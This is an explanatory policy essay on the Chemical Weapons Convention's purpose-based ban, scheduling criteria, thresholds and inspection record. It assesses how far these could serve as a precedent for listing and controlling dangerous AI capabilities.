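# The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules as a precedent for restricting dangerous AI capabilities

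## What the Convention bans, what it lists, and the question for AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires member countries to destroy any they hold. It also regulates part of the chemical industry and leaves the rest free to trade. Member countries report certain toxic chemicals, and the plants that handle them, to an international body in The Hague, whose inspectors visit some of those plants to check the reports.

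The Convention thus bans one kind of weapon completely but places fairly light controls on the industry that could make it, which is why it interests people who write rules for artificial intelligence. A few AI capabilities might help someone kill on a large scale, but most are useful or harmless, and few governments want to give those up.

### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bars each State Party (a country bound by the treaty) from ever developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons. It also bars them from making military preparations to use such weapons, and from helping or encouraging anyone else to do what the treaty forbids. The scope of these bans depends on what counts as a chemical weapon, which Article II defines without naming any substance.

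The Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical reactant used at any stage of making a toxic chemical. All toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. Munitions designed to release these chemicals, and equipment designed for use with those munitions, are also chemical weapons. Each part counts on its own, so an empty shell designed for nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

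Article II permits four groups of purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as the testing of gas masks;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, which is how armies may go on using poisonous rocket fuels;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control, so that police may use tear gas although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

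The drafters defined the purposes for which toxic chemicals are allowed, rather than defining a "chemical weapons purpose". As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, a toxic chemical held for any other purpose is a weapon. The burden therefore falls on the holder, who has to satisfy two tests. The first is intent. The second, which the OPCW calls the principle of consistency, is whether the chemicals held match the stated purpose. A defence laboratory could keep a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, to check whether its masks leak, because that quantity fits the purpose. Several tonnes would be far more than mask testing could explain, so the sarin would be a chemical weapon even if nobody had put it in a shell.

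The drafters defined the weapon this way for two reasons. Most toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses, so a ban on the substances themselves would have closed much of the chemical industry. Chemists also keep making new ones. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that the drafters wanted to cover future poisons as well as past ones. A fixed list could not have done that. The criterion also settles cases that the text does not mention. A weedkiller used to poison people can be a chemical weapon, and so can a drug that acts on the central nervous system.

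The Convention binds governments, and Article VII requires each State Party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids to states, and to back this with criminal law. In return, Article VI gives States Parties the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, and requires that the rules be applied in a way that avoids hampering economic and technological development.

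### Three lists that direct the inspectors

A ban by purpose is hard to police. Inspectors cannot tell from a chemical alone what its owner intends to do with it, and they could not visit every site in the world that holds something poisonous. The negotiators therefore added an annex with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, each with its own level of control. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty, the choice of chemicals was based on their toxicity, their history in chemical warfare and their commercial usefulness. Every year, each State Party sends the OPCW a declaration of its relevant chemicals and plants. It must open the declared plants to inspection under rules that differ by schedule.

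The Convention's ban is separate from its schedules, though people often confuse the two. To prevent this, the lists in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* open with the statement that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons." Factories lawfully make phosgene in bulk as an ingredient of plastics, although it killed people in the First World War and is on Schedule 3. Chlorine is on no schedule, but anyone who uses it as a weapon breaks the Convention exactly as if it were listed. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes that chlorine has been used this way in recent years.

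The schedules also determine some of the treaty's prohibitions, in addition to guiding declarations and inspections. Article VI separately prohibits the production, acquisition, retention, transfer and use of chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list, so a country can break the rules on a Schedule 1 chemical without intending to poison anyone. States Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A scheduled chemical can never qualify as a riot control agent, because the definition excludes it.

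The Convention also controls chemicals that are not on its lists. Governments must declare some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors may visit them, because their equipment could be used to make other products. Article VI requires each government to take the measures needed to restrict *all* toxic chemicals and precursors, listed or not, to permitted purposes. The lists focus international attention on a small part of chemistry, and national law has to cover the rest.

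### The OPCW, its members and the end of the stockpiles

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Convention. All States Parties belong to it, and each has one vote in its Conference, which normally meets once a year. A 41-member Executive Council supervises the work between those meetings. Sixteen of its seats normally go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the states that clumsy inspections could harm most have a strong influence on how the OPCW runs them. A Technical Secretariat does the inspecting. The Convention requires it to be as unintrusive as it can while still doing its job, and to ask only for the information it needs.

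The Convention followed decades of partial measures, including the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of poison gas in war but left countries free to make and store it. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, adopted the Convention's text on 3 September 1992. The Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, six months after Hungary became the 65th country to ratify it. Some major powers joined late. The OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018) lists the United States and China as depositing their ratifications on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect, and Russia that November.

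The OPCW has 193 member states, made up of 189 of the UN's 193 members plus the Holy See, the State of Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue. The four UN members outside it are Israel, which signed the Convention in 1993 but has not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have not signed. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East, gives this membership as of September 2025.

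In July 2023 the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it, which completed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that States Parties had ever declared. This achievement is separate from the control of industry and should not be used as evidence that such control works. Destruction dealt with a finite stock of weapons that governments owned and had agreed to give up, and it could be finished, whereas industrial control deals with private companies making useful products and has no end date. The treaty covers the two tasks in separate articles, with separate inspections. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections concerned with chemical weapons and 4,891 of industry. Industrial control is the relevant precedent for AI, where there is no agreed stockpile to destroy.

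The word "declared" matters too, because inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed what it reported much more easily than that it reported everything. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never verify that its declaration was complete. When the Assad government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised about the declaration were still open. Any system that begins with declarations will have the same weakness.

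### What a model is, and what it means to test one

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, translating a contract, writing software and working through a problem in organic chemistry. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A program built only to look for tumours in X-rays, by contrast, is narrow. Developers train a general-purpose model on enormous amounts of text, computer code and other material, repeatedly adjusting it to improve its output. They don't program each ability separately, and some of the resulting abilities surprise them.

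Training a model adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it further on new material. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After that, the developer has no practical way to recall the copies, and users can try to remove any safeguards it trained into the model.

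A capability is something that testing shows an AI model can do, such as translating Portuguese. A list of dangerous capabilities might include finding an unknown flaw in software and writing a program that exploits it, or guiding a person with little training through the steps of making a dangerous pathogen.

A capability test is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. Testers might ask a model several hundred expert questions about laboratory work, or have it try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. In a more expensive test, they give one group of novices access to the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well the groups do. This comes closer to measuring how much the model adds to what a person could already do, which is what a regulator wants to know.

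The results of such tests depend more on the tester than those of chemical analysis do, which matters for any attempt to copy the schedules. A chemist can identify sarin in a sample by its structure, and a second competent laboratory should get the same answer. A model's score depends on how the testers word the task, which tools they let the model use and how long they let it work. A high score shows that the model has the capability, but a low one may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to elicit it, and someone else may find it a month later.

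### The question for AI

The first layer of the Convention, the general purpose criterion, already covers chemical weapons developed with AI. It bans developing a nerve agent for an attack, whether the person gets help from a chatbot or a textbook. Governments could write similar bans by purpose for other harms without mentioning AI, but these would be as hard to police as the chemical ban would have been without its lists.

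The harder question about the second layer is whether governments can list a few AI capabilities and control those while the rest of the industry carries on much as before.

Controlling chemicals involved several steps, in roughly this order: sorting the dangerous ones from the others, setting the amounts at which controls begin, sending inspectors, winning companies' cooperation and keeping the lists up to date. Each step relied on physical facts about chemicals. A scheduled chemical has a structure that chemists can write down. It takes up space, more of it has to be manufactured, and a plant that stops making it can go on making other things. A model's weights can be copied at almost no cost, and a single copy can serve a great many users, so it is not obvious what AI controls would measure in place of tonnes. A model's capabilities are also not stored separately, as chemicals can be.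 The knowledge that lets a model help a pharmaceutical chemist with a failed reaction may be largely the same knowledge that would help a poisoner.

Much therefore depends on separability, the degree to which a dangerous capability can be removed or withheld without harming the model's other abilities. If separability is high, an AI schedule could resemble a chemical one, with strict rules for a few items and little burden on everyone else. If it is low, listing a capability will in practice mean listing every model good enough to have it, and those are likely to be the models the industry most wants to sell.

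## Sorting chemicals into three lists

The three schedules contain 47 entries. To draw them up, negotiators had to decide which toxic chemicals and precursors deserved international attention and how much each should get. They wrote their criteria into the treaty as guidelines at the start of the Annex on Chemicals, and the same criteria apply to any chemical that a government later proposes to add. Most cases depend on how dangerous the chemical is to the purpose of the Convention and how much of it is made and used legitimately.

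### The guidelines, criterion by criterion

The guidelines the OPCW publishes with the lists address similar points for each schedule, but their wording weakens from one list to the next.

| Criterion | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Past development, production, stockpiling or use as a chemical weapon | None | Past production, stockpiling or use as a chemical weapon |
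| Danger of the chemical itself | High risk: toxicity and other properties that *would* enable its use as a weapon, or a structure close to that of a toxic chemical already on Schedule 1 | Significant risk: toxicity and other properties that *could* enable such use | Risk: toxicity and other properties that *might* enable such use |
| Role as a precursor | Use in the final single technological stage of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical | Use in a reaction at the final stage of forming a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 toxic chemical, or other importance in producing one | Importance in producing a Schedule 1 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor |
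| Legitimate use | Little or none | No production in large commercial quantities | Possible production in large commercial quantities |

Schedules 1 and 3 have almost the same criterion for a chemical's history, so a record of use in war is not enough to distinguish a nerve agent from an industrial gas that armies once put in shells.

The guidelines' criterion on danger includes "other properties" as well as toxicity because a very poisonous substance can still make a poor weapon, for instance if it breaks down in storage or will not spread through the air. Under the criterion on structure, governments can put a chemical on Schedule 1 because it closely resembles one already there and they expect it to behave in the same way, even if nobody has yet made a weapon from it.

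A precursor's danger depends mostly on how close it is to a finished weapon. Schedule 1 covers precursors used in the last stage of production, wherever that stage takes place, including inside a munition. Some shells keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing and let them react in flight. If the schedule didn't cover reactions inside munitions, the makers of these shells could have argued that they held no listed chemical. Schedule 3 includes chemicals used earlier in production to make other precursors.

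The final row of the table covers commerce, and its criterion differs by schedule. Schedule 1 depends on whether a chemical has any real peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 depend on how much of it industry makes. A chemical with several valuable uses can therefore still belong on Schedule 2, as long as the market for it is small.

Governments must take these criteria "into account", but the treaty sets no numerical cutoffs and no method for weighing one criterion against another. In 1992 the chairman of the negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament reported that years of tough talks had not produced complete consensus on the lists. Some placements were plainly bargains. BZ, which incapacitates people by acting on the central nervous system, went on Schedule 2 even though the United States had once stockpiled it as a weapon. Negotiators recognised its particular risk by giving it much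 lower thresholds than other chemicals on that list.

Delegations applying the same two questions also disagreed about two precursors of nitrogen mustards, which are blister agents. Some wanted to move the precursors from Schedule 3 to no list at all. Others thought the risk and the quantities produced made them candidates for Schedule 2. As a compromise, the precursors stayed on Schedule 3. The chairman linked this to a second compromise, which exempted companies that only consume Schedule 3 chemicals from declaring them. The exemption mattered to many firms because refineries use one of the two precursors, methyldiethanolamine, to clean natural gas.

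### Families and single substances

Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors. The OPCW's current Schedule 1 has 12 entries in part A, including four that governments added in 2019, and four in part B. Schedules 2 and 3 consist mainly of precursors, many of them far less poisonous than the weapons they can be used to make. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition of the lists, has three toxic entries and 11 precursors in Schedule 2, and four toxic entries and 13 precursors in Schedule 3.

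An entry may name a single substance, such as ricin, or describe a whole family by its structure. The first entry on Schedule 1 is a family that includes the nerve agents sarin and soman. Its members share a core with two carbon groups attached. One can be any of four small groups, and the other can be any group of up to ten carbon atoms. Even without counting rings or mirror-image forms, there are 879 options for the second group, so this one entry covers more than 3,500 chemicals, most of which have probably never been made.

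The drafters used families because chemicals with similar structures often have similar effects. If Schedule 1 had named only sarin, a weapons programme could have added a carbon atom and produced an unlisted nerve agent. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a visual guide for diplomats, explains that families let governments control such variants without naming each one.

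Whether the schedules cover a chemical depends more on its structure than on its registry number. Chemists and customs officers often identify substances by these numbers, but the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has advised against relying on them alone. In the board's view, a version of a scheduled chemical with different isotopes or a mirror-image structure is also scheduled, whether or not it has its own number.

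Nobody can print the full lists, because some entries cover whole families of chemicals. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, States Parties declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023. A larger OPCW database holds 35,942 but is still incomplete. The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database 2022* (2022) warns that the families make an exhaustive version impossible. The 47 entries are rules for recognising a scheduled chemical, and a chemist can apply them to a molecule that did not exist when the negotiators wrote them.

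Broad rules also cover useful products. The OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022) lists 49 chemicals from Schedules 2 and 3, based on declarations up to 2014, and 22 of them belong to one Schedule 2 family of phosphorus compounds. Many are flame retardants for foams, curtains and other fabrics. To reduce this problem, the drafters exempted by name the insecticide fonofos from the phosphorus family and two common industrial chemicals from another Schedule 2 family.

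Each of the 17 entries in Schedule 3 names a single chemical rather than a family, and all 17 are among the 49 most traded. The treaty does not explain why it names these chemicals individually, but doing so makes sense for a list of bulk goods, where a loose definition could have covered whole product lines that nobody was worried about.

### Five chemicals put through the criteria

Sarin is easy to classify because it meets every Schedule 1 criterion that applies to a toxic chemical. Governments have produced it, stockpiled it and used it to kill people, and it has no commercial use. The Schedule 1 precursors have no commercial use either. For each one, the OPCW guide lists the civilian products made from it as "Nothing".

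The nitrogen mustard HN2 is harder to classify because it is also a medicine. Several countries produced nitrogen mustards as weapons around the time of the Second World War. In the 1940s doctors began giving HN2 to patients with cancers of the lymphatic system, and some still prescribe it as a gel for a skin lymphoma. It is still on Schedule 1. The criterion is "little or no use", and patients need only tiny amounts, so strict control adds some paperwork without ending the treatment. The Convention lets countries make and keep Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical, research and protective purposes. One of the OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* notes says more generally that chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2 can have important scientific and economic uses.

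The three lists are not a complete ranking of poisons. Botulinum toxin, which doctors inject in minute doses to relax muscles, is among the most poisonous substances known, yet it is not listed. An earlier draft had it on Schedule 2, and some delegations wanted to keep it there because the Biological Weapons Convention, which also covers toxins, has no inspection system. The chairman of the Conference on Disarmament removed it because the view with the most support was that two toxins already on Schedule 1, ricin and saxitoxin, were enough to show that the treaty covers toxins. On danger alone, botulinum toxin had as strong a claim to be listed as either of them.

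Thiodiglycol is not very toxic, but it is an important precursor to sulfur mustard, a blister agent. Manufacturers also use it in inks, dyes, plastics, lubricants and some medicines, which is far too much peaceful use for Schedule 1. They do not make it on the scale of a bulk chemical, however, so it went on Schedule 2.

Thiodiglycol and triethanolamine are both fairly harmless in themselves, and both are precursors of mustard agents on Schedule 1. Triethanolamine, which is used in personal care, home maintenance and automotive products, is on Schedule 3. Under the guidelines, the clearest difference between the two is the size of their markets.

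Phosgene shows the effect of commerce even more clearly. Its use in the First World War meets the Schedule 1 criterion on history, and its toxicity meets the one on danger. But industry makes it in bulk for polyurethanes, polycarbonate plastics, insecticides and medicines. That alone rules out the description "little or no use" and puts phosgene on Schedule 3.

Chlorine is not on any of the lists, although it seems to fit Schedule 3 quite well. Armies used it as a weapon in 1915, a large enough dose is lethal, and industry makes it in enormous quantities. The guidelines allow this omission because they give governments factors to consider and do not require them to list every chemical that qualifies. The most likely reason for the omission is that water companies and plastics makers use so much chlorine that an inspector who found some would learn almost nothing about the owner's intentions.

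### Strict control where commerce is smallest

Under these placements, the more a chemical matters to ordinary business, the more lightly the Convention controls it. The OPCW's (2025) figures for 2024 show this pattern. They also cover the declared plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, which the treaty calls other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

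| Category | Declarable sites | Share of inspectable sites visited in 2024 | Inspector-days per visit | Declared international transfers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 39% | 21 | 29 shipments |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 18% | 18 | about 9,336 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 3% | 10 | about 569,311 tonnes |
| OCPFs | 4,617 | 3% | 8 | no figure |

Schedule 1 had only 28 sites worldwide, about one in 200 of the sites that governments had to declare. Schedule 3 trade was about 61 times Schedule 2 trade by weight, yet inspectors visited a much smaller share of Schedule 3 sites and spent roughly half as long on each visit. The trade figures count only transfers between countries, so they leave out chemicals that companies make and use domestically. That probably excludes most phosgene, a Schedule 3 gas that is hazardous to ship. Including domestic use would probably widen the gap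 in volume between the two schedules.

The sorting keeps the economic loss low because a chemical with a large market should never reach Schedule 1. This means nobody has to calculate what a ban on free trade in sarin would cost. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) describes Schedule 1 as the most tightly controlled list, "particularly as these chemicals have very few peaceful uses". Similarly, the negotiators in 1992 did not usually count the Schedule 1 rules as part of industry verification, because industry had so little use for the chemicals.

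Restricting nerve agents cost chemical companies little because they were not selling any. Equally strict limits on phosgene could be expensive for companies that make polyurethane foam. The Convention is therefore evidence that governments can tightly control dangerous things at small cost when those things have almost no market. It does not show whether any dangerous AI capability meets that condition.

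The three lists also help inspectors focus on the most informative evidence. Finding an undeclared flask of sarin is important because there are few innocent reasons to have one. Inspectors would expect to find a tank of phosgene at a plastics plant, so visiting every phosgene producer as often as every Schedule 1 laboratory would take many more inspectors and mostly confirm legitimate use. The chemicals whose restriction least disrupts legitimate work therefore also tend to be the ones whose discovery is most informative.

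### Are the most available poisons the least controlled?

The Convention's guidelines mostly treat easy availability as a reason for less control, since a chemical that industry makes in bulk moves down the lists or off them. For public safety, it ought to count as a reason for more control, because a person who wants to poison a crowd would find it much easier to get an industrial gas than to make a nerve agent.

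Trade records strengthen the objection. For 2023, the sending and receiving countries both declared 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 shipments. For Schedules 2 and 3, the OPCW counted 807 transfers between States Parties above the declaration threshold, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies. The records are therefore much weaker where the tonnage is larger, although discrepancies can have mundane causes, such as different ways of recording the same cargo, and do not show that anyone diverted a chemical. Seven States Parties also declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to countries outside the treaty.

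The ban on chemical weapons applies equally to every toxic chemical, listed or not. This settles the legal status of unlisted chemicals but does less to prevent their misuse, because a ban alone does not provide a way to detect that a cylinder has gone missing.

The guidelines measure risk to "the object and purpose of this Convention", and the negotiators' main fear in 1992 was that a government would build a military arsenal. In such an arsenal, nerve agents are far more dangerous than phosgene or chlorine, because a small quantity can do as much harm as a very large quantity of the older gases. A government that wants nerve agents must also obtain particular precursors and equipment, which inspectors can look for. Concentrating on the rarer and deadlier chemicals was therefore a sensible use of a small inspectorate.

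The system worked less well against people content with a crude weapon, as the chlorine attacks in Syria showed. Putting chlorine on a stricter list might not have stopped those attacks, since a government determined to use it could still have bought it for its waterworks. The guidelines rank chemicals by their value to a serious weapons programme, so they are a poor measure of what someone could do with a stolen cylinder. Protection against that depends mainly on national licensing, site security and the police.

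## Setting thresholds, declarations and inspections

After listing a chemical, governments must decide how much of it a site may handle before it has to be reported, and how much before inspectors can visit. Controls that began with the first gram would cover thousands of laboratories and workshops, more than inspectors could handle, while thresholds set too high would let a weapons programme stay below them. The Convention's Verification Annex sets the amounts in Part VI for Schedule 1, Part VII for Schedule 2, Part VIII for Schedule 3 and Part IX for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

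The quantities below are per year unless the table gives another basis, and visits can run past the maximum if the inspected country agrees.

| Rule | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired per year | None | None | None |
| Declaration | Any production at a country's main facility or its one extra facility for protective work; over 100 g at other facilities | Over 1 kg of BZ, 100 kg of other toxic chemicals or 1 tonne of a precursor | Over 30 tonnes of one chemical | Over 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals at a site, or over 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine at a plant |
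| Inspection | Every declared facility | Over 10 kg of BZ, 1 tonne of other toxic chemicals or 10 tonnes of a precursor | Over 200 tonnes in total, counting chemicals above 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes in either case |
| Minimum notice | No fixed figure in Part VI | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum visit | No fixed figure; depends on risk | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Trade | States Parties only, with 30 days' notice and no re-export | States Parties only | Countries outside the treaty must supply an end-use certificate | No rule |

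According to NACWC's *Thresholds*, inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 but less than seven for Schedule 3, and for most OCPFs the two thresholds are the same.

### Schedule 1: a ceiling for the whole country

The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, prohibits a State Party from ever holding more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. That is far less than a military stockpile, but plenty for testing gas masks or making a cancer drug.

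Most production has to take place at one government-approved site per country, which the treaty calls the single small-scale facility. Part VI restricts the equipment there as well as the output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The country may not set up the production line to run continuously. It must give the OPCW diagrams and an equipment inventory at least 180 days before a new facility starts work, and inspectors check the vessels on their first visit. Making nerve agent in bulk there would require bigger vessels, which inspectors could compare with the original plans.

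A country may also approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others to make up to 10 kg each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. All of them report twice a year, once on what they plan to make and once on what they made, how much they used and the most they stored at any time.

Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine do not have to be declared to the OPCW, which does not routinely inspect them. This exempts ordinary university chemistry, but 100 grams of a nerve agent is enough to kill many people. Part VI does not limit the number of such laboratories, and they are subject only to the one-tonne ceiling and national law.

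The trade rule has needed at least one amendment. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days before a Schedule 1 shipment. An added paragraph lets them give notice as late as the time of transfer for shipments of five milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic use.

### Schedules 2 and 3: thresholds for each site

Schedule 2 thresholds apply to the amount at each site. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* requires a declaration if a plant made, processed or consumed more than the threshold in any of the previous three years, or expects to do so in the next. A company that stops using a Schedule 2 chemical may therefore have to keep declaring it for up to three years. Its declaration has to name the chemical, give the quantities and explain what they were for, including whether the company used them on site, sold them domestically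 or exported them.

Governments also report national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. The OPCW can then compare one country's exports with another's imports, which is how it found the trade discrepancies described earlier.

On their first visit to a Schedule 2 site, inspectors assess how much risk it poses and how often they should return. They consider the toxicity of the chemicals and of the products made from them, the quantities stored, the plant's capacity and how easily someone could convert it to make weapons. The OPCW and the government then normally sign an agreement on how later inspections will run. Inspectors look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, check that production matches the declaration and examine records to see whether any of the listed chemical is missing.

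The Schedule 3 rules require much less. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, only producers have to declare their sites, and they report output in broad bands, the highest being "above 100,000 tonnes". Inspectors see records only if the inspected country agrees that this would help. They can confirm that a plant is not making nerve agent, but they have little chance of noticing that a few tonnes of phosgene have been diverted.

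Schedule 3 trade with countries outside the treaty also depends largely on trust. The buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for permitted purposes and will not be passed on to anyone else, and it names the end users. The Convention has banned sales of Schedule 2 chemicals to those countries since 2000, three years after it took effect.

### Watching plants that make nothing on the lists

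Part IX, which covers "other chemical production facilities" (OPCFs), is the closest the Convention comes to supervising general capacity, so it is an important comparison for general-purpose AI models.

*Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers "discrete organic chemicals", which include nearly every carbon compound, with exceptions for carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates. A government must list each site that synthesised more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a single unscheduled chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine and is made at one plant within the site. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and sulfur mustard contains sulfur, so a plant that works with these elements probably has some of the equipment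 and experience a weapons maker would want. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, the main ingredients of petrol, are exempt.

Declarations for these plants need little detail. The government gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of relevant plants and a tonnage band, but does not have to name the chemicals. Inspectors mainly check that the site is not making anything on Schedule 1. They concentrate on the declared plants, where the inspected country may manage their access to protect trade secrets. They need the country's agreement to look at other parts of the site.

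Tonnage is a crude measure of the ability to make weapons. A factory that produces very potent drugs in small batches may have the sealed equipment and careful handling that nerve agents require, but produce far less than 200 tonnes. A large maker of simple solvents may exceed the threshold and be much less suitable. Another problem is that the threshold counts only production "by synthesis", and some factories now use microbes or enzymes to do the chemistry. According to the OPCW, the agenda for States Parties' 2024 consultations on industry inspections included both highly active drug ingredients and biological processes.

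### How the OPCW picks sites, and the cap on visits

The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs for inspection by weighted lottery. The weights reflect geographical balance and what the OPCW knows about each site. For OCPFs, Part IX adds proposals from States Parties. Since 2014 the OPCW has also given a lower chance to sites with more than one kind of declared plant if inspectors have already visited them under either set of rules. No site can receive more than two visits a year under either set of rules.

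Each country also has a yearly cap, which covers Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections together. The limit is three visits plus 5% of its declared sites in those two categories, up to a maximum of 20:

*cap = the lower of 3 + 0.05 × N and 20, where N is the number of sites*

A country with 20 sites can receive four visits a year, enough to reach a fifth of them. At 340 sites the cap reaches 20 visits, or about 6% of the total. It stays at 20 for a country with 1,000 sites, so inspectors can visit at most 2% of them. The formula therefore lets inspectors visit the smallest share of sites in the countries with the largest chemical industries, although these have the most capacity that a government could misuse.

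### The United Kingdom in 2025

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows what these rules mean for one mid-sized industry. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, and the law obliges them to supply information and admit inspectors. In 2025 it collected these declarations of the previous year's activities:

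| Type of declaration | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | 9 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 66 |
| Smaller amounts, for national totals only | 253 |

Most of the paperwork therefore came from organisations below the thresholds for declaring a site. Britain sets no minimum quantity for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so even small users must report them. National licensing also fills part of the gap left by the 100-gram exemption. Britain licensed 11 organisations to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, but only one had to make a Schedule 1 declaration under the treaty.

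The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain that year. Three were at producers of unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples at one of them. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, where inspectors visited the Schedule 1 facility and the site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. All five ended without unresolved issues.

If each declaring organisation counts as one site, the cap was 3 + 0.05 × 66 = 6.3, so Britain could have received six Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections but received three. The cap does sometimes limit inspections, however. By the same calculation, Britain had reached it in 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2024.

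The cap also falls as an industry shrinks. In 1998, 153 British organisations declared unlisted organic chemicals and 14 declared Schedule 3 production. Those figures gave Britain a cap of about 11, nearly twice the present one.

### How often inspectors come, and what they find

The OPCW reports that it carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 States Parties up to August 2025. Inspectors made 241 visits a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. The number rose to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024. The 2024 total matched the number budgeted but was 17% below the 2015–2019 level.

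At the end of 2024 governments had declared 5,502 sites, of which 5,072 were above the inspection thresholds. Half of the declared Schedule 2 sites were below them. The average gaps in this table follow from the OPCW figures for 2024:

| Category | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
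| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| OCPFs | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The inspection budget limits the worldwide total more than the national caps do. Eighty countries had OCPFs open to inspection, and most could receive at least three inspections. Their caps almost certainly add up to more than 200, but the OPCW carried out only 147 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections.

Inspecting a small share of plants each year can still be useful, depending on what the inspections are meant to catch. Suppose that every OCPF has a 3% chance of a visit each year and that each year's draw is independent. A single plant that cheats for five years then has about a 14% chance of being inspected in that time. If a government needs ten plants for its programme, the chance that inspectors visit at least one over the same five years is about 78%. Inspectors may visit a plant and miss the cheating, and the real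 lottery is weighted, but the calculation suggests that random inspection is a much bigger threat to a large programme than to a small hidden one.

Detection would be harder still because inspectors give notice and take few samples. Five days' notice is long enough to move drums out of a warehouse. Chemical traces in the equipment may be harder to remove, but inspectors took samples at only six of the 200 sites inspected in 2024 and at none in 2021 or 2022. Part VII requires sampling at Schedule 2 inspections, yet at least 36 of the 42 in 2024 did not include it.

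The inspections mostly turned up problems with paperwork. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance in 2024, but 11 visits left issues that needed further attention. After 108 visits, more than half, they recommended adding information to the declaration. They also visited three OCPFs that were not subject to inspection, because of mistakes in the declarations. The absence of violations is reassuring only to the extent that such visits would have detected them.

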